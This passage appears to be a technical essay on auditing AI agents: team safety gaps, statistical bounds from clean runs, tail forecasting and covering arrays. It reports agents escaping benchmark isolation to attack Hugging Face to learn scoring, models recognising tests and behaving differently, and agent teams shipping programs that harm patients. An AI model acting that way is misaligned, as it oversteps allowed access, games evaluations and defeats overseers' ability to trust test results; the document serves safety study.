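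A restriction is simpler still. The file system can combine the check and the save into one operation that nobody can interrupt, so the colleague's change comes before both or after both. If it comes after, the summary is already in the folder, so the system must also prevent anyone from opening up access to a folder that contains salary data.

After the audit, a supplier may also update a tool, the developer may replace the language model, or users may begin to ask for different things. OpenAI warns that people's use of AI has shifted in the past few years, so old public conversations may not reveal the failures that occur today. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses that could lead a new model to misbehave. An auditor can deal with software changes by naming the exact versions in the certificate and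 repeating the audit when one changes. New kinds of requests are harder to deal with because there is no version change to show that the audit needs repeating.

### Teams of agents

A company might audit one agent and then deploy nine copies of it as a team. Each copy now receives assignments and results from the others, so its histories no longer appear in the tree the auditor searched. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether safe behaviour carries over by comparing a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. The team's project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

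One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

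The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, this share was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

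The models ranked differently on a second task, in which the agents had to write a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. Most of the popular articles were misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An auditor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

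Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. The average gap across models was 24 points, but fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. This evidence is correlational, and the link was weaker for the news task. The language model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link look stronger.

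Having agents review each other's work or share a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file. The study covered only Claude models. In tasks with conflicting goals, a lower safety score reflects a different compromise, which need not break any rule.

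Searching the single agent's tree for longer would not have revealed any of this. The auditor has to test the team as one system, which has a much larger tree. Alternatively, a restriction can apply to the team's final product. For example, a gate that rejects any program catching fewer than 95% of known sepsis cases works the same way whether one agent or nine wrote the program.

### A boundary that did not hold

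An audit also assumes that the agent can affect only the systems in the tree. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

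Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their numbers are approximate, and METR (2026) notes that their data did not include all the activity related to the attack. They also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and left much of this work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

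A tree based on the test's intended design would have left out messages between agents and actions on Hugging Face's systems, though both were possible. An auditor could have searched that whole tree, found no attack, and been wrong about what the agents could do.

More search would not have helped. A better model could have included the possibility that the isolation would fail, but it would not have prevented the attack. Only a restriction that held could have prevented it, and an auditor who relies on such a restriction has to test it separately.

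### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can tell from the task or the history that it is in a test. Test runs and real runs may therefore lie in different parts of the tree, and a policy can be safe in one part and unsafe in the other.

Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 76 to 89%, and guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure what the models can recognise when asked directly. During an ordinary task, a model might not make this distinction, or might not act on it.

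There is less agreement on how much recognition changes behaviour. OpenAI reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently in one can diverge substantially. A high recognition score therefore gives an auditor a reason to check whether a model's test results are misleading, but doesn't prove that they are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

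Suppose the office agent leaks the salary file in one real run out of 1,000. It recognises nine tests out of ten as tests, and never leaks the file in those. The auditor will measure a rate of about one leak in 10,000 runs. At 5,000 tasks a day, the auditor will expect a leak every two days, but there will actually be about five a day. Running more tests would reduce the random error in the measured rate, but not this bias.

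More realistic tests reduce this error, though the auditor can't be sure that every clue is gone. A restriction, such as a gate that blocks outside mail, avoids the problem because it works the same way whether or not the agent recognises a test. So does a proof that covers every permitted action.

### Models that allow more than the world does

One reply to these difficulties is that a model of the environment can be inexact as long as it allows everything the world can do. People who verify software call such a model an over-approximation. Let W be the set of trajectories possible in the world, M the set the model allows, and U the set of unsafe ones. If M contains all of W and nothing from U, then W contains nothing from U either.

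An auditor can avoid making many predictions by using a model that lets a server return any text and lets colleagues change any setting at any moment. The proof of the $1,000 spending limit already works this way, because it holds for every response from the environment as long as all payments go through the gate. The auditor can also treat the other members of a team as a source of arbitrary messages.

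Auditing M can cause false alarms, because an unsafe trajectory in M may be impossible in the real world. If M allows any colleague to open any folder at any time, every save might leak the salary summary, so a gate based on M would block every save. In reality, perhaps only two administrators can change the settings, and the folder has been closed for years.

Even a low rate of false alarms can interrupt many tasks and create hours of review work. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, and each task takes 50 actions. A task then has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of finishing without a false alarm, so the gate interrupts about 39% of tasks. At 5,000 tasks a day, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms if every task continued after each one. At two minutes per alarm, human review would take about 83 hours a day.

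The auditor can reduce false alarms by narrowing the model, for example by assuming that only the two administrators can change settings. This is safe only if the assumption is true. If a third person also has access, the narrower model leaves out a real branch, and the proof may miss a real leak. Each exclusion therefore needs its own evidence, such as the file system's list of permissions.

Over-approximation also can't replace an enforced boundary. The auditor can easily allow for arbitrary messages from other agents, because a gate can be safe whatever its agent has read. But if the model lets an agent act on any outside system without passing through a gate, almost every action could lead to harm, and the auditor can't certify anything useful. To exclude those actions, the auditor needs evidence that the network and the machines block them, which searching the action tree can't provide.

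## What can sampled or selected runs establish?

An auditor can estimate how often a fixed agent fails by running it many times. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failures are, not on the size of the action tree. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million is unsafe, the auditor needs about three million runs without a failure. The auditor can also select runs that cover every combination of a few events. A few hundred runs may be enough for this, but they can rule out failures only if no failure requires more than a few events.

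### How many clean runs does a bound need?

Suppose the auditor gives the office agent n tasks, drawn at random from the tasks it will handle in use, and the judge labels each run. If each run is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the share of unsafe runs in the sample typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

This formula doesn't depend on the branching factor or the depth. A thousand runs give the same precision for a four-round task as for a 50-round task with 10^115 trajectories, although the longer runs take more compute. The auditor doesn't have to list the trajectories, because running the agent in its environment samples them according to their probabilities.

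If all n runs are safe, the estimate is zero, but p may still be positive. The probability of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% bound, the auditor finds the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Three thousand clean runs give a bound of one in 1,000, and three million give one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure in the sample raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

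At ten minutes each, three million runs would take 57 years on one machine. Running them on a thousand machines would take about three weeks, which is expensive but possible.

The judge's mistakes affect the bound. If the judge misses half of all unsafe runs, a clean record of n runs proves only that p is below 6/n.

The tasks also have to vary as much as they will in use. Running one request 10,000 times measures only the risk of that request in that wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^-12, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. For the riskiest rewording of that request, it was 0.0015, or about one harmful answer in 700 tries.

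The bound also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled, so three million runs with ordinary e-mails give no bound on how often an attacker's e-mails will cause a failure.

### How does risk build up over many uses?

A small risk per task can become a large one over a year. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the office agent, which handles 5,000 tasks a day, this gives:

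| Risk per task | Clean runs for a 95% bound | Chance of a failure in a day | Chance of a failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.5% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.005% | 1.8% |

Suppose the company will accept at most a 5% chance of any unsafe run in a year. The risk per task then has to be below one in 36 million, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 107 million clean runs. That is nearly 60 times the agent's workload for the year, and the ratio is the same for any workload. Testing alone therefore can't show before deployment that the agent meets this limit, unless test runs are much cheaper than real ones.

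An average failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose the office agent fails in 3% of runs. It may fail every time on 3% of tasks, or it may fail one time in five on 15% of tasks and never on the rest. If the auditor runs each task once, the two cases look the same, but in the second the auditor sees a failure on only about a fifth of the tasks where the agent can fail. Running each task several times would distinguish the two cases.

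### From short runs to long ones

Risk also grows with the length of a run. If each round is unsafe with the same probability q, whatever happened in earlier rounds, then a run of T rounds is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − q)^T. Suppose the office agent fails in 1% of ten-round tests. A 50-round run is as long as five of these tests, so its risk would be 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

This calculation can underestimate or overestimate the risk of longer runs. If the agent never opens the salary file in the first ten rounds but often does later, the short tests can't reveal any leak of that file. If one task in 100 begins with a misleading instruction that always causes a failure, and nothing else is dangerous, longer runs are no riskier than short ones. A failure rate of 1% over ten rounds is compatible with any rate from 1% to 100% over 50 rounds.

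Butler and Finelli faced the same problem with programs such as flight controllers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their analysis assumes a constant probability of failure per input. Without it, they note, a tester would have to estimate a separate probability for every point in a mission, each time putting the system in a random state typical of that point. An auditor could do something similar by saving long runs at round 40 and restarting the agent from there many times. But the saved runs have to come from real 50-round tasks, so the auditor would still need some long runs.

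### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Developers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 on missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. A system that fails with probability 10^-9 in ten hours runs for about 10^10 hours between failures on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

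Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as its developers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of repair, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight controller that handles ten inputs per second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. This estimate depends on the generous assumption that a trend seen over three orders of magnitude would continue for another 11.

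An auditor faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale when a developer repairs an agent after each failure. Clean runs from before a repair are evidence about the earlier version, so to use the 3/n bound, the auditor has to restart the count with the final version.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft systems in that a company can run thousands of copies of an agent, while Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system on test. This makes a bound of one in a million feasible, but not one in a billion. Three billion ten-minute runs would take nearly six years on 10,000 machines, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

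Later work on software has not removed this limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A tighter upper bound on risk has to come from other evidence, such as a proof that a gate blocks the unsafe action.

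### Can an auditor forecast failures that tests have not shown?

The 3/n bound treats all clean runs alike. But an agent that came close to failing in many of its runs is probably more dangerous than one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use how close runs came to failure to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

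The analysis starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. It may be above zero even if the model has refused the prompt every time. The auditor can estimate it by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, the auditor can calculate it exactly from the model's token probabilities.

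The forecast concerns the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It gives a rough idea of the most dangerous prompt among n. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points often lie near a straight line. Extending the line predicts Q(n) for a much larger n.

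On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8, and one in 1,000 is above 10^-4, so the exponent halves from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will be above 10^-2, and one in 100,000 above 10^-1. The auditor would then expect a deployment with 100,000 prompts to include one prompt that causes a failure in about a tenth of its runs, even though the 1,000 test prompts may have produced no failures.

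Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance and used small subsets to forecast how bad the worst prompt in larger ones would be. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so many of the misses must have been large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and underestimates matter most for safety.

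The method can also predict the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. These forecasts, made from 1,000 prompts, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many other ways. The longest extrapolations covered a factor of 1,000, while a public deployment may be a million times larger than its test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

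### What later work found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low.

They traced such errors to several causes. A sample of ten high scores is noisy, and the usual way of placing them on the plot makes forecasts slightly too high on average. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most worrying errors arise when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. In one experiment, prompts with specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts would miss them 87% of the time, but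 a deployment of 891 prompts would include at least one 94% of the time. No forecast based on ordinary prompts can predict these attacks if the scores on those prompts carry no information about them.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the forecasting method. They trained a model so that its worst scores fell closer to the predicted line, while discouraging changes that would make it riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained on a risk score might lower its score without becoming safer. An auditor would need a separate measure of harm to check whether this had happened.

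Angell and colleagues improved the input to the forecast by estimating the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one particular sentence. They randomly split their 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment (70%), and the test set predicted the worst risks in the deployment well. This was easy to predict, though, because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and with 25 versions of each original request, nearly all of the originals must have had versions in both.

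A forecast can indicate that a developer has run too few tests, even when every run was safe. It can't replace the zero-failure bound in a certificate, because nobody can check from the test data alone that the line continues beyond that data.

### Covering every combination of a few conditions

Random runs repeat common situations many times and may never reach some rare ones. An auditor who wants each situation to occur at least once can choose the runs instead.

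Suppose ten conditions might affect the office agent, such as whether the network is slow, the mailbox is full or the request is urgent. Each is either true or false, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Suppose also that any failure depends on at most three of the conditions. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards institute, uses the same numbers and calculates that there are 120 ways to choose three conditions out of ten. Each group of three has eight combinations of values, which makes 960 cases to cover. Every test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 120 of these cases, one for each group. Eight tests would be enough if no case were covered twice, and 13 are enough in practice.

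A set of tests like this is a t-way covering array, where t is the number of conditions in each group (here, three). With v values per condition, the array needs at least v^t tests. For fixed t and v, its size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

This could help with the fixed, deterministic office agent, whose environment can respond in 5^50 (about 10^35) ways over 50 rounds. If the auditor can impose any of the five responses in any round, a few hundred runs would cover every combination of responses in any three rounds, and so find every failure that depends on only three responses, however far apart. If the agent picked its actions at random, each test would need many runs.

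### Covering every order of a few events

Some failures depend on the order of events. The office agent leaks the salaries if it opens the salary file, copies its contents into a report and then sends the report outside the company, but not if it sends the report first. Chee, Colbourn and colleagues define a set of tests for such failures in *Sequence Covering Arrays*. Each test contains all the events in some order, and every possible order of any t events occurs in at least one test, possibly with other events in between.

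Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, give a small example with four events and t = 3. For the office agent, let A be opening the salary file, B copying it into the report, C renaming a folder and D sending the report. There are 4! = 24 ways to order all four events, but six tests cover every order of any three:

| Test | Three-event orders it covers |
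|---|---|
| A D B C | ADB, ADC, ABC, DBC |
| B A C D | BAC, BAD, BCD, ACD |
| B D C A | BDC, BDA, BCA, DCA |
| C A B D | CAB, CAD, CBD, ABD |
| C D B A | CDB, CDA, CBA, DBA |
| D A C B | DAC, DAB, DCB, ACB |

The leak needs the order ABD, which occurs only in the fourth test. The six tests cover 24 three-event orders without a repeat, so no smaller set could cover them all.

The saving is much larger with more events. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* lists these sizes:

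| Events | Tests for any 3 in every order | Tests for any 4 in every order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 22 | 134 |
| 40 | 32 | 198 |

Ten events can occur in 3.6 million orders, and 40 events in about 10^48.

Kuhn and colleagues explain why the arrays stay so small. A random test puts any three chosen events in a given order with probability 1/3!, or one sixth. Some test must therefore cover at least a sixth of the orders still missing. If the tester always picks the best test, the number missing after k tests is at most

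U × (1 − 1/t!)^k,

where U is the number of t-event orders at the start. With 40 events and t = 3, U is 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280, and the formula falls below 1 after 61 tests. The NIST array needs only 32.

The same factor of t! limits the method. Any t events have t! orders, and each test contains just one of them, so an array needs at least t! tests. That means at least 6 tests for three events and 720 for six events. An array that covers failures requiring ten particular events in one order would need at least 3.6 million tests.

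Kuhn and colleagues used a sequence covering array to test a critical system in which people connected several devices to a laptop. Its eight steps had about 7,000 meaningfully different valid orders, far too many to try by hand. They started with 12 tests for seven of the steps and adapted them because some steps could not come before others. The tests found several errors that depended on the order of more than two events, which one test and its reverse would have missed.

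The method has two further restrictions when applied to agents. Each event occurs exactly once per test, but an agent may open a file or send a message many times. The auditor also can't set the order of an agent's actions without replacing the policy under audit. The arrays therefore suit events that the auditor controls, such as when an e-mail arrives or a password expires. They can also test a gate, because the auditor can send it tool calls in any order.

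### Do failures really need only a few conditions?

The strongest evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with studies of other programs. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough information to analyse, testing all pairs of settings would have found 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST still relies on this pattern. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they can't guarantee finding every defect.

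These figures probably understate the number of complex failures, because they count only failures that someone noticed and understood. A fault that takes nine conditions to trigger may exist in the same programs without ever having caused a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also say that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's behaviour depends on its whole conversation.

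A related idea is the small-scope hypothesis of Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy, that most design errors show up in some small example. Alloy's analyser therefore checks every case up to a chosen size, such as three users, three files and three messages. This often works because the mistakes are in the rules, and a few objects are enough to expose them. But some failures appear only in larger cases. If the office agent can lose at most $100 per payment, it takes at least 11 payments to lose more than $1,000, so checking every run with ten payments would miss such a loss.

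For agents, the number of steps a failure needs is different from the depth at which it appears. The salary leak may need only three actions, but the agent could open the file in round 2 and send the report in round 45. A search that stops after five rounds would miss this leak, while a sequence covering array allows for such gaps because the events don't have to be adjacent.

There is little direct evidence on either number. One source of examples of agent failures is SafeAudit, the system Chen and colleagues used to find failures that safety benchmarks miss. In the main test, it generated 500 requests for each environment, based on 25 patterns of tool calls. The agent could fail when it looked something up, when it acted on the result, or when it should have checked whether the action had worked. In one case, the agent replied to the right invoice but took the payment link from a different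 e-mail thread.

Failures like this one take only a few steps. But SafeAudit's results can't show that longer failures are rare, because Chen and colleagues asked for sequences of three to five tool calls. They name long tasks as future work. Short tests would probably also miss failures like the attack on Hugging Face described earlier, in which hundreds of agents built up a shared effort through tens of thousands of messages and files.

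SafeAudit shows how incomplete a set of selected tests can be. With GPT-4o-mini, between 13% and 78% of the new cases remained unsafe, depending on the environment, even after the agent had received all the rules extracted from the benchmark. The range was 7 to 13% for GPT-5 across five environments and 28 to 46% for Qwen3-32B. SafeAudit's cases remained unsafe at a higher rate than those from two simpler generation methods in 31 of 36 comparisons.

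The share of unsafe cases eventually levelled off as Chen and colleagues added more cases. New cases were failing about as often as before, so the search was still finding failures, and the plateau is not a sign that few remain.

### Turning found failures into a rate

SafeAudit's 7 to 13% for GPT-5 comes from cases written by a language model that was told to look for problems and to discard patterns that simple rules could block. Real users send such requests with some unknown, probably much lower, frequency, so the figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 would fail in an office. A search aimed at failures finds more of them because it visits dangerous branches more often than the agent would in ordinary use. The share of failures it finds therefore depends on both the search and the agent.

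If the auditor knows how much more often the search visits each branch, they can correct for it. Suppose the office agent leaks the salary file in one run out of 1,000. The auditor alters the agent so that it leaks in half its runs, which makes each leaking trajectory 500 times as probable. In 1,000 altered runs, about 500 will leak. Each counts as 1/500 of a failure, so together they count as one failure in 1,000 runs, the original rate. In general, the weight of a trajectory is its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues used this correction, and for single responses it matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

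SafeAudit's cases can't receive such weights because nobody knows the probability that a user would send each request. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this problem by defining a distribution of prompts in advance. Their system, RareTrap, starts with random prompts from that distribution and keeps those with the worst responses, say the worst tenth. It then generates variations of these prompts, accepts only those whose responses are at least as bad as the cutoff, and again keeps the worst tenth. After five such rounds the remaining prompts represent the worst 1/100,000 of the distribution. If a fifth of them cause a failure, the estimated failure rate is

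(1/10)^5 × 1/5 = 2 × 10^-6.

The method needs only a model's responses, so an outside auditor can apply it to a commercial model. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often 12 models would produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of those models would produce extremely repetitive ones. Some estimates used as few as 200 responses. But the researchers prompted the models with strings of tokens generated from random numbers, which few users would type. They describe the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of failure rates in use.

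Reweighting becomes less reliable as runs get longer. Over several turns, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its turns, according to a formula that Angell and colleagues propose but did not test. Suppose an agent takes a rare option with probability 0.1 at each choice, and the auditor raises this to 0.2. Each choice multiplies the average squared weight by

0.1²/0.2 + 0.9²/0.8 = 1.0625.

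After 50 choices, the average squared weight is about 21, so by the usual rule of thumb 1,000 altered runs give about as much information as 48 equally weighted ones. After 200 choices, the average is about 180,000, and a few runs with enormous weights determine the estimate. An auditor can keep the weights more even by altering the agent at only a few steps, but has to know which steps lead to the failure. Otherwise, ordinary runs may give a better estimate, even though most of them will be safe.
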